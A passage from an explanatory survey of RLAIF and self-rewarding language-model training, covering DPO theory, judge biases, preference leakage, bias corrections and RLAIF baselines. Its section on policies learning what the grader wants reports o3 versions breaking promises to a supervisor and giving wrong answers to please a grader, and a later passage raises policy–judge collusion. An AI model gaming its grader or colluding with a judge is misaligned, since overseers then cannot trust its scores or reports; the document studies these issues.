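The log-ratio of $\pi_1$ to $\pi_0$ then equals that of $\pi_0$ to $\pi_{-1}$, apart from a constant, so the reward never changes. After $K$ rounds, the policy is the one the original DPO training would have produced with $\beta/(K+1)$ instead of $\beta$. In this ideal case, self-labeling only weakens the penalty. Real gains must come from the length correction, old preference data, or differences between practical training and the exact solution.

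Whether DICE relies on the model's own judgment depends on how that term is defined, because its reward extends the preferences in UltraFeedback, which came from other AI models, to new answers. Chen and colleagues saw no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

### Mathematics, one step at a time

Yuan and colleagues' model gained little in mathematics, where a long solution can look convincing despite one fatal mistake. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the model judge individual steps instead of whole solutions. The model writes six candidates for the next step and compares them in pairs. The steps with the most and fewest wins form a DPO pair, and the solution continues from the winning step. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math models.

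| Model and method | Base model | After seed training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole answers | 36.1 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, single steps | 36.1 | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 72B, whole answers | 48.6 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| 72B, single steps | 48.6 | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |

Judging single steps did better at both sizes, as one would expect if gains depend on how easy the judging is. But some of the differences are unreliable. The 72B model's apparent collapse in the last round of whole-answer judging comes almost entirely from six problems in two small competition sets. The 7B model's results on MATH, a larger benchmark, are more reliable. Three rounds raised its accuracy there from 69.5% to 73.3% when it judged steps, and from 69.0% to 70.2% when it judged whole answers.

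Seed training contributed much more than self-judgment, accounting for 15 points of the 7B model's 20-point gain in the single-step version. The seed examples of judging came from OpenAI's o1, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that agreed with a separate model trained to recognise correct steps. The policy therefore learned to judge from stronger outside models before it began judging its own answers.

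### Why the gains stop

As a policy improves, its worst answers improve along with its best. Wang, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers from four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between their scores shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two became much more alike.

They argue that this starves DPO of its learning signal. The gradient for one pair is

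$$\nabla_\theta\ell=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big],$$

where $\hat r$ is $\beta$ times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. When each round uses the latest policy as its reference, $\hat r$ starts at zero, so the factor in round brackets starts at one half every time. The term in square brackets can shrink, however. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that its size is at most a constant times the distance between the internal representations of the two answers. If the answers become nearly identical, raising the probability of one while lowering that of the other amounts to almost nothing.

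The proof doesn't show how quickly this happens, because the constant may differ from pair to pair. A small gradient also needn't mean a small update, since common optimisers such as Adam rescale it. The loss of information may do more harm than the small gradient, because when two answers are about equally good, a judge's choice between them depends more on noise, and the model then learns from that noise.

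One remedy is to take the chosen and rejected answers in each preference pair from different points in training. In each round, the current policy scores seven of its own answers and seven from the initial SFT model. The lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected answer, and it usually comes from the SFT model if the policy has improved. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model, which approximates the policy after further training and writes seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the current policy's best, it replaces that answer as the chosen one. The current policy then trains on the revised pairs, and the temporary model is discarded.

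Each round involves two training runs, so Wang, Wang and colleagues compared two rounds of this method with four ordinary ones. Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.9% on AlpacaEval, compared with 19.9% for ordinary self-rewarding. Using only the old rejected answers, without the temporary model, gave 25.7% after four rounds, so most of the improvement came from the old answers. The full method's advantage was three points for Llama 3.1 70B and nearly zero for Llama 3.2 3B, which gained little from either form of self-rewarding.

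This result is hard to reconcile with the case for on-policy data, because the rejected answers increasingly come from a model that the policy no longer resembles. Lowering the probability of answers that the policy would rarely write anyway can't directly change its behavior much. The method plausibly succeeds because the older answer in a pair is more reliably the worse one, so fewer labels are wrong. But the two answers also differ in everything else that training has changed, such as length. The policy's answers averaged 2,063 characters after two rounds, up from 1,324 for the SFT model.

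Wang, Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, an existing judge model. The 6-billion-parameter version did about as well as self-judgment, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better, both with ordinary self-rewarding and with their own method. Self-judgment therefore has no special advantage beyond not needing a second model, and some of the early plateau comes from the limits of the judge.

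### What the theory guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for iterative self-rewarding. In their model, the reward for an answer is its log-probability under the current policy, $r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Each round samples $n$ pairs of answers and trains on the differences between their rewards, with the current policy as the reference.

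The exact solution shows what this reward does. Substituting it gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)}{\beta}\Big)=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. These become 66%, 24% and 11% after one round, and 87%, 11% and 2% after two. The process makes the model more confident in its most likely answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

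The theorem concerns exactly this kind of confidence. Let $y_t^*(x)$ be the answer to which the round-$t$ policy gives the highest probability. After $T$ rounds, with high probability,

$$P_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n},\qquad B_T=c^{-1/2}+\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

The left side is the share of prompts for which the final policy gives its most likely answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. The $\kappa_0$ on the right is the average of $1/\pi_0(y_0^*\mid x)$ over prompts, which is large when the initial model gives even its most likely answer a low probability. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability of the policy's most likely answer for any prompt in any round, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely and second most likely answers. The symbol $\lesssim$ omits logarithmic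 factors. The theorem assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are above zero, that $\beta$ is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt n$, and that the set of models considered contains the best policy for each round's objective.

The bound doesn't support Fu and colleagues' conclusion that iteration overcomes a poor start. They emphasise the last term, which contains the initial model's weakness and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But $c$ covers every round, including the initial model, so $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$. After one round, $B_T$ is therefore at most $2/\sqrt c$, and it never falls below $1/\sqrt c$, so further rounds can at most halve it. A poor initial model means a small $c$, which raises this lower limit however many rounds follow.

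The bound is also too loose to be useful for long answers. If a model's favourite answer to some prompt has 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about $10^{-23}$. Each round would then need more than $10^{22}$ pairs for the bound to be informative.

Even a tight version of the theorem wouldn't cover the method that Yuan and colleagues introduced, which uses prompted verdicts instead of log-probabilities as rewards. A log-probability reward always ranks the model's most common answer first, whereas a prompted verdict can rate a rare answer higher, which is how a model could learn to prefer its better answers. Prompted judges also often favour long answers, while log-probability rewards tend to favour short ones because every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. Fu and colleagues point to experiments in which log-probability rewards beat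 trained reward models on reasoning tasks, which makes sense where a model's most common answer is usually right. The theorem would need an assumption of that kind to guarantee better answers, and it doesn't include one.

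## How the judge's errors reach the trained model

A judge's mistakes affect the policy most when they follow a pattern.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and a judge with the same preferences records the wrong winner in a random 20% of comparisons. A then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of the labels. The labels understate the preference but still favor A, so a reward model trained on enough of them will learn to score A higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same point about human raters, and add that more labels do not remove errors in one direction, even if each rater makes them independently.

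Suppose the judge adds a bonus $b$ to the score of every long answer. Like any error in the reward, this multiplies the odds of a long answer against a short one by $\exp(b/\beta)$, regardless of the number of labels. For example, say a policy starts out writing a short answer and a long one equally often, the short one is better by 0.2 points, and $\beta=0.1$. With a correct judge, the best policy writes the short answer 88% of the time. With a length bonus of 0.3, the long answer scores 0.1 higher, and the best policy writes the short one only 27% of the time.

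More labels make the reward model more likely to learn the judge's mistaken preference for the long answer. The judge prefers the long answer in 52.5% of comparisons, so in a sample of 100 labels the short answer still wins a majority about a quarter of the time, and the reward model learns the right order by luck. With 10,000 labels, this almost never happens.

Further rounds don't help either, because the reward model already predicts the judge perfectly. If the reference model stays fixed, the policy writes the short answer 27% of the time after every round. Updating the reference model each round lowers that to 5% after three rounds.

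### Length and style

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured several such bonuses in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They had a model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they compared the choices of three judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models with the majority choice of three human raters on 100 pairs of answers.

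Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The judges disagreed with people most on length and vagueness. A vague answer here makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The test questions were mostly about research, where vagueness is plainly a fault. The reward models did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with people more than half the time.

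A reward model can also exaggerate a mild tendency in its labels. In a sample of the reward models' training data, a structured answer beat an unstructured one 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) show how the choice of judge affects the trained policy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical questions, using the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues, and changed only the judge between runs. The table gives results on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with answers cut off after 1,024 tokens (roughly 4,000 characters).

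| Judge during training | HealthBench score | Mean length (characters) | Answers of 4,000 characters or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.266 | 1,610 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 3,016 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 3,869 | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 4,260 | 76.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 4,742 | 97.0% |

Every run used the same rubric, so a rubric alone doesn't prevent answers from growing longer. The low score for gpt-oss-120b is mostly an effect of the length cut-off. When answers could run to 8,192 tokens, every judge's policy scored at least 0.296. The long answers were evidently no worse by HealthBench's criteria, but a longer answer has more chances to satisfy a list of criteria, and the score doesn't reflect how long an answer takes to read.

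### The judge's own text, and text like it

Judges may also favor their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. Raw comparisons are a poor measure of it, because a model that writes better answers ought to rate them higher. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models rate their own answers and other models' answers. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rated their own significantly higher, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model rated theirs significantly lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experiment controlled for confounding factors.

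*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test of self-preference. On prompts that the judge answered wrongly, the test compares how often the judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from another model of similar ability. Only the difference counts as self-preference, because any judge is unreliable on questions it can't answer.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared each judge's ranking of a given medical answer with the rankings of a panel of outside judges, and still found some self-preference after accounting for position and generous scoring. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect by only about 8%, so hiding that information is not much of a safeguard.

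A judge can favor the answer that more closely resembles its own writing, even when both answers come from the same policy, as they usually do in RLAIF. Training then moves the policy toward the judge's style. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges systematically favor models that make mistakes similar to their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) checks whether the probability a judge assigns to each answer explains a preference for its own model family. When the judge's own answers are among the candidates, as GPT-4 Turbo's were in Direct Nash Optimization, self-preference can also lead the judge to choose its own answer.

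#### Preference leakage

A judge may overrate a model that learned from it or from a related model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They trained one copy of a student model on data from GPT-4o and another on data from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had both teachers judge both students. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate from its own teacher exceeds its average win rate from the two teachers. For example, if each student's win rate is 60% from its own teacher and 40% from the other, the score is 20%. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B as the student.

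| How the student learned | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers the judge wrote | 23.6% |
| SFT on answers from a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| SFT on answers from a model of the judge's series | 8.9% |
| SFT on answers from a newer series of the judge's family | 2.8% |
| DPO on pairs the judge labeled | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to RLAIF. Its 5.2% would correspond to win rates of about 53% and 47%, a much smaller effect than copying the judge's answers produced. This makes sense because a label conveys only the judge's choice between two texts, not its wording, format and tone as an example answer does. But many developers fine-tune on a strong model's answers before preference training, so a policy can pick up a judge's habits from both example answers and labels.

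The score was close to zero when the two teachers were GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so leakage isn't universal. The score also doesn't show which judge is right, since two judges may value different things. Style explains part of the effect. In a later test, the score for the GPT and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after another model neutralised the style of the answers. The judges could hardly tell which answers came from their own students, so asking a judge whether it recognises a text won't reveal the problem.

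### Agreement with the user

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the flattering version of an answer about half the time, while the three judges chose it 75 to 85% of the time. One flattering answer, about the benefits of exercise, praises the user's "insightful question" before giving any information.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka et al., 2026) calculates how a judge's preference for agreement can affect the trained model. In the experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answers trivia questions after the user has stated a belief in a wrong answer. The model can give only the correct answer or the user's, and it initially picks the user's 3.1% of the time. The judge is the same model, instructed to reward agreement. At a KL penalty of $\beta=0.25$, the exact solution agrees with the user's error 37.7% of the time.

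The experiment shows how easily this kind of bias can go unnoticed. A developer who checked the judge on the model's usual answers would have found it nearly always right, because the model nearly always answered correctly. The experiment doesn't measure how sycophantic an ordinary judge is, since the researchers built the bias into this one on purpose.

### Factual mistakes

Judges also miss factual errors, far more often on some tasks than on others. Li, Xiao and colleagues found this early in *HRLAIF* (2024), where they used GPT-3.5-turbo to label responses to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts. Human evaluators checked 500 pairs from each main category. The table shows how often they agreed with the labels from the plain judge and from a hybrid procedure that gives the judge the standard answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

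| Prompts | Plain judge | Hybrid labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Other, such as summaries and reading comprehension | 57% | 57% |

The judge was right 48% of the time and gave higher scores to detailed and stylish responses, so its errors did more than add noise. Where its verdicts were unrelated to correctness, the reward model could learn only style from them.

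The trained policy behaved accordingly. People preferred its responses to the original model's more often than not, but the share of responses they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. Comparing responses can hide such a decline because people still prefer a well-written wrong answer to a badly written one. With hybrid labels, satisfaction rose by 2.08 points instead. The test set had only 240 prompts, so these changes amount to 11 and 5 prompts, and the label accuracies are more reliable.

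Stronger judges still make such mistakes. In another experiment by Dandapanthula and colleagues, a Qwen3-8B judge scored clinical notes for completeness against the transcript of a doctor's appointment. The rubric gave credit for recording vital signs, and the judge overrated notes that invented plausible ones.

### Policies that learn what the grader wants

A policy can pick up these faults without any concept of a judge, because training makes long or flattering answers more common. It might also learn a more general strategy: work out what its grader rewards and produce it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one act alike as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

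To separate the grader's preferences from those of OpenAI's leadership, the researchers changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned two copies, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at any cost, while the leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a task that required a certain tool, but the copies had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

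The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later versions also tended to follow the grader more in tests with harmless coding preferences, such as which kind of loop to use. When the grader wasn't one of the two parties, sensitivity to the preferences of users, developers and a fictional EU law changed much less over the run.

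*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a late version of o3 that was asked for a random odd number. Stray metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. The researchers chose this example for effect, but in their targeted tests the o3 versions reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts. The account also cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

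The o3 run trained capabilities and wasn't RLAIF, so nobody knows how strongly preference training against an AI judge has this effect. There is some reason to expect it, because attending to the grader raises reward in many different training tasks. If it occurs, fixing a biased judge becomes less effective. The policy may learn what the new judge rewards without becoming more likely to do what its developers want, and its good scores would then be weak evidence about how it behaves when nothing is grading it.

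### Shared blind spots

The judge and policy often come from the same model family, and in self-rewarding they are the same model. If both have learned the same false claim, the judge gives it a high score when the policy outputs it, and training reinforces it. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, add that a capable policy and its judge might collude. In what they call an exploratory analysis, they checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they could fail. RLHF and RLAIF differed only on collusion, which requires both the policy and the judge to be AIs.

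Some evidence supports using a judge from another developer as a precaution. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge's preference for a particular animal could reach a policy through its scores for meaningless syllables or numbers when the judge and policy shared a base model, but they detected no transfer from judges of another family. However, *Great Models Think Alike* reports that different models' mistakes are becoming more correlated as their capabilities improve, so judges from different developers may offer less protection than they used to.

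Human raters make systematic errors too. They often reward structure and length, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review research showing that raters tend to prefer responses that match a user's views. They also hypothesize that stressful working conditions can shift many raters' choices in the same direction, so checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal the problem. They propose ways to test for this effect but haven't yet measured it.

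Replacing the AI judge with people wouldn't remove bias, but it could make the judge's errors less likely to coincide with the policy's. People who misjudge an answer because they are tired or flattered do so for different reasons than the model that wrote it, so they have a chance of noticing what an AI judge related to that model would miss. That advantage shrinks on technical questions, where people may not know the answer either.

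### Trusted labels where training will lead

A developer with a small budget for expert labels has to choose which responses to label. Typical responses from the current policy are a poor choice if the judge's worst errors are on rare ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues quantify this. Let $h$ be the true reward, $r$ the judge's reward after correction, and $\rho$ the distribution from which the labeled responses come. If $J$ is the RLHF objective computed with the true reward, then in the notation of the first section

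$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_r)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\beta}\;\max_{t,\,y}\frac{\pi_t(y)}{\rho(y)}\;\operatorname{Var}_\rho(h-r).$$

The left side is the loss from training on $r$ instead of $h$. The variance measures the errors that remain on the kind of response the experts labeled. The ratio in the middle measures how poorly those responses cover the ones that training may produce. In this ratio, $\pi_t$ ranges over the best policies for all rewards between $r$ and $h$. If a response makes up 0.1% of the labeled sample but could make up half of the trained policy's output, the ratio is at least 500.

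The true reward is unknown, so the method, called envelope sampling, considers every reward within some distance of the judge's. Each of these rewards has a best policy, and the method samples a response in proportion to the highest probability that any of those policies gives it. In practice, developers can train a trial policy against the uncorrected judge, sample from it, and keep its less probable responses more often. Experts label the responses that are kept, the developers correct the judge, and training starts again from the original model. The guarantee assumes that the judge's reward is not too far from the true one, which developers usually can't verify.

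In the experiment on clinical notes, eight labeled notes were enough to make a difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra served as the trusted source in place of physicians, and a related model used the labels to rewrite the judge's rubric. The policy, Qwen3-4B, then trained for 128 steps of DPO.

| Policy | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
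| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The gain over the untrained policy is tiny, so the method's benefit here was preventing damage. Both trained policies scored higher on completeness with the original judge, so that score would not have revealed the damage.

In the trivia experiment, correcting the judge on 256 ordinary samples left the error rate above 33%, while correcting it on 256 envelope samples reduced the rate to 2.1%. Covering all 116 question-answer pairs took about 450 envelope draws but more than 14,000 ordinary draws, because ordinary sampling kept returning correct answers that needed no correction.

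Iterative RLAIF already produces responses from a trained policy in every round, so a developer could send a small share of them to experts.

### Several judges

Averaging several judges' ratings reduces the errors they don't share. If one judge adds 0.3 for length and another adds 0.1, the average still adds 0.2, a smaller bias than the first judge's but larger than the second's. Liu, Harrington and colleagues found this pattern on HealthBench. A policy trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge scored 0.296, one trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.338, and one trained on the average of their ratings scored 0.307.

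Ignoring responses on which the judges disagreed worked better. When their ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale, the method replaced the response's reward with the average reward of its group, which gives the response an advantage of zero in GRPO. This affected about 5% of responses and raised the score to 0.347. The best combination, which also gave more weight to the more confident judge, reached 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. On GPQA-Diamond, the margin was much smaller, 0.412 against 0.406.

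Disagreement between judges can expose an error only if one of them doesn't make it. If both favor long answers, they agree, so the bias goes undetected and the policy learns to write long answers. Choosing judges that differ in developer and training data, as Liu, Harrington and colleagues did, makes shared errors less likely but can't rule them out.

### Checks against known answers

The hybrid procedure of Li, Xiao and colleagues changes the judge's task for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The judge extracts each response's final answer and compares it with the standard answer, and every correct response then ranks above every wrong one. The judge still compares the reasoning in correct responses, but it doesn't choose between two wrong ones, so those pairs contribute nothing to the reward model's loss.

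Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 34 points, while the cost of labeling nine responses to a prompt rose only from 0.32 to 0.35 yuan. The procedure needs something to check responses against, as do programs that run code or look for required keywords, so it made no difference to open-ended questions or summaries.

### Corrections for known biases

Developers can subtract a bias they know about. A penalty $c$ on long answers changes the factor $\exp(b/\beta)$ to $\exp((b-c)/\beta)$, which equals 1 when the penalty matches the bonus $b$. A larger penalty creates a bias toward short answers. In Liu, Harrington and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini as judge, a length penalty cut the average answer from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. The cut-off at 1,024 tokens favored short answers in that test, but the penalty evidently removed a lot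 of text that wasn't needed to meet the criteria.

For features such as jargon or vagueness, which are harder to measure than length, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated pairs in which the version that exaggerates the feature loses, and fine-tuned the reward models on them. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Most of the disagreement remained, but scores on RewardBench stayed about the same, so the correction did little harm elsewhere.

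A judge can favor models that learned from it, and adjusting its scores reduces this bias more than prompting it differently. Li, Sun and colleagues tested remedies on human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a model that had learned from GPT-4, the judge. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred that response than wrongly rejected it. The difference was 17.8 points at first, 18.3 with a changed prompt and 15.6 with written reasoning. Adjusting the judge's scores using a held-out set reduced it to 7.3.

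## RLAIF as a baseline in experiments

Papers that report beating RLAIF have compared against very different baselines. *MACPO* (2024), which studies how weak models can help train stronger ones, has a baseline called RLAIF that runs DPO on labels from a teacher built on Llama 2 7B. Lee and colleagues mostly used the far larger PaLM 2 L as judge, with a reward model and REINFORCE. *MACPO* also has a self-rewarding baseline, in which the student, Llama 2 70B, scores its own answers. This is also RLAIF in the broad sense, with a judge ten times the size of the 7B teacher.

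Preference data can affect results more than the choice of algorithm. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that high-quality preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, while PPO beat DPO by at most 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains. A new method trained on high-quality preference pairs could therefore beat an RLAIF baseline trained on mediocre pairs solely because of the difference in data.

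When a new method beats RLAIF in an experiment, the result shows only that it works better than the version of RLAIF tested, according to the evaluator used. RLAIF might have won with a stronger judge or fresher responses. The result also doesn't show whether either method beats the simplest use of a strong model, which is training the policy to copy its answers.

### Copying the judge's answers

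Sharma and colleagues tested that simplest use. They took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with answers from GPT-3.5. They call the model that writes answers for SFT the teacher, and the judge the critic. Their RLAIF arm had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts.
2. For each of the other prompts, GPT-4 compared an answer from GPT-3.5 with one from the fine-tuned model.
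3. They ran DPO on these pairs.

The arms compared with RLAIF used only SFT, on either GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. Sharma and colleagues used only 10% of the prompts for SFT in the RLAIF arm because Llama 7B had improved very little with more. They paired a teacher's answer with a student's, instead of the usual two student answers, because this produced better policies.

The base models came from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers on AlpacaEval with those of an instruction-tuned GPT-3. RLAIF could raise the win rate more than ten points above that of SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, and only Llama 7B gained much less. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat RLAIF for every base model. The pattern was the same when Claude replaced GPT-4.

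Sharma and colleagues then also used GPT-4 as the teacher in the RLAIF arm, for both the SFT stage and the preference pairs. This made the starting model much better, but AI feedback added little or nothing over SFT on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. They concluded that the usual gains from AI feedback come almost entirely from pairing a weak teacher with a strong critic.

They also swapped the preference data between two models. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% with pairs that contained its own answers and 68.5% with pairs that contained Llama 7B's. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own and 47.6% with Mistral's. The base model mattered far more than the source of the student answers. One answer in every pair came from the teacher in either case, so this seems to be only weak evidence against the value of on-policy data.

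#### The bandit explanation

To explain how imitating a teacher could outperform RLAIF, Sharma and colleagues simulated a bandit problem, in which a policy chooses one of 100 actions and receives a reward. The strong teacher's choices center on the 80th percentile of true reward and the weak student's on the 40th. The SFT policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. For RLAIF, the student produces 500,000 pairs of actions, the true reward determines the labels, and a reward model learns from them. The new policy is the exact solution for that reward model, with the student as the reference and $\beta=0.1$.

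This policy improves on the student but gets less reward than the imitator, even though the labels come from the true reward. The student hardly ever tries the best actions, so the pairs contain almost no information about them. A smaller $\beta$ would let the policy move further from the student, but the policy would then depend on the reward model where it is least reliable.

RLAIF could outperform imitation if the student's samples included actions above the 80th percentile. Iterative RLAIF can produce such samples because each round draws its pairs from a better policy. Sharma and colleagues labeled one set of pairs, so their finding applies only to one-round RLAIF.

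The bandit doesn't fully explain the experiments either. When GPT-4 was the teacher, every pair contained one of its answers, so the data had plenty of good responses. GPT-4 presumably rated its own answer above the student's most of the time. DPO would then have taught the student mainly to write like GPT-4, which SFT does directly.

#### How far the finding extends

The February 2024 preprint by Sharma and colleagues used only DPO. The final version adds a small PPO experiment with Mistral 7B, in which PPO improved on the SFT model by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO and about 20 for SFT on GPT-4's answers. This agrees with the main result but is weak evidence for it. Sharma and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters to save compute, and they suspect that limited compute hurt PPO's performance. The reward model may also have been unsuitable, because it was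 trained to compare GPT-3.5's answers with the student's but was used in PPO to rank the student's answers against one another.

Sharma and colleagues point out that using GPT-4 as both critic and evaluator should favor RLAIF, which trains directly on the evaluator's preferences. This makes the result more surprising. But using GPT-4 as the evaluator also favors a model that has copied its style. The preference leakage experiment showed that copying a judge's answers biases the judge much more than DPO on its labels does. A different evaluator might have put RLAIF ahead for some base models. Tuning was also uneven, because Sharma and colleagues tried several learning rates for SFT but fixed both the learning rate and $\beta$ for DPO.

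They don't extend the conclusion to human feedback. People who write example answers in bulk may not put much effort into them, yet may prefer long, detailed answers when they compare several. The policy can then learn something from their preferences that it couldn't learn from their examples.

Later evidence supports a narrower version of the finding. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* is an overview that repeats the criticism without a new test. Lee and colleagues had found that RLAIF can beat SFT even when the judge is no larger than the policy, and the self-rewarding experiments also produced gains without a stronger critic. A gap between teacher and critic is therefore not the only source of improvement. None of these results shows that RLAIF beats SFT on answers from a judge that writes much better than the policy, so developers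 with such a judge still have good reason to try SFT first.

### RLCD, an early method that beat RLAIF

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, changes how the preference pairs are made. Ordinary RLAIF samples both responses from the same prompt, so they are often about equally good and hard to judge. RLCD samples one response from a prompt that asks for a harmless answer and the other from a prompt that asks for a harmful one. It labels the first as preferred without using a judge, then trains a reward model and runs PPO as usual.

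One example shows the problem with ordinary RLAIF pairs. A user asks for help making an insulting claim about somebody. Both RLAIF responses help, and the judge gives one a 58% preference for no good reason. In the RLCD pair, one response warns that the claim is probably false and could do lasting damage, while the other encourages the user.

The policy was always LLaMA 7B. Either LLaMA 7B or LLaMA 30B generated the preference data, and in the RLAIF baseline the same model also judged it. People compared 200 pairs of outputs per task, and GPT-4 compared 1,000. In the human comparisons, the two methods' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. The table gives RLCD's results against RLAIF.

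| Task | 7B data, human score | 7B data, GPT-4 win rate | 30B data, human score | 30B data, GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 | 84.8% | 4.71 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 | 85.4% | 4.51 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 | 78.5% | 4.76 | 35.9% |

RLCD easily beat RLAIF when a 7B model generated the preference data. With data from a 30B model, the human scores were nearly tied, and the two evaluators disagreed about which method was better on story outlines.

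Much of this is due to the baseline's judge. The reward model trained on the 7B judge's harmlessness labels agreed with people on only 35.6% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. RLCD's reward model agreed with people on 52.4%, slightly above chance. Yang and colleagues note that Constitutional AI had needed solved examples in the prompt and a judge of well over 10 billion parameters to beat chance on harmlessness. Their baseline used a 7B judge without solved examples, which they left out of every method to keep the comparison even.

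To separate the effect of the labels from that of the responses, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's response pairs but had the judge relabel them. With data from the 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on RLCD's automatic labels in 76 to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task. With data from the 30B model, the two kinds of label did about equally well on harmlessness and helpfulness, and the judge's labels did better on story outlines (63.6%). RLCD's labeling advantage therefore depended on having a weak judge.

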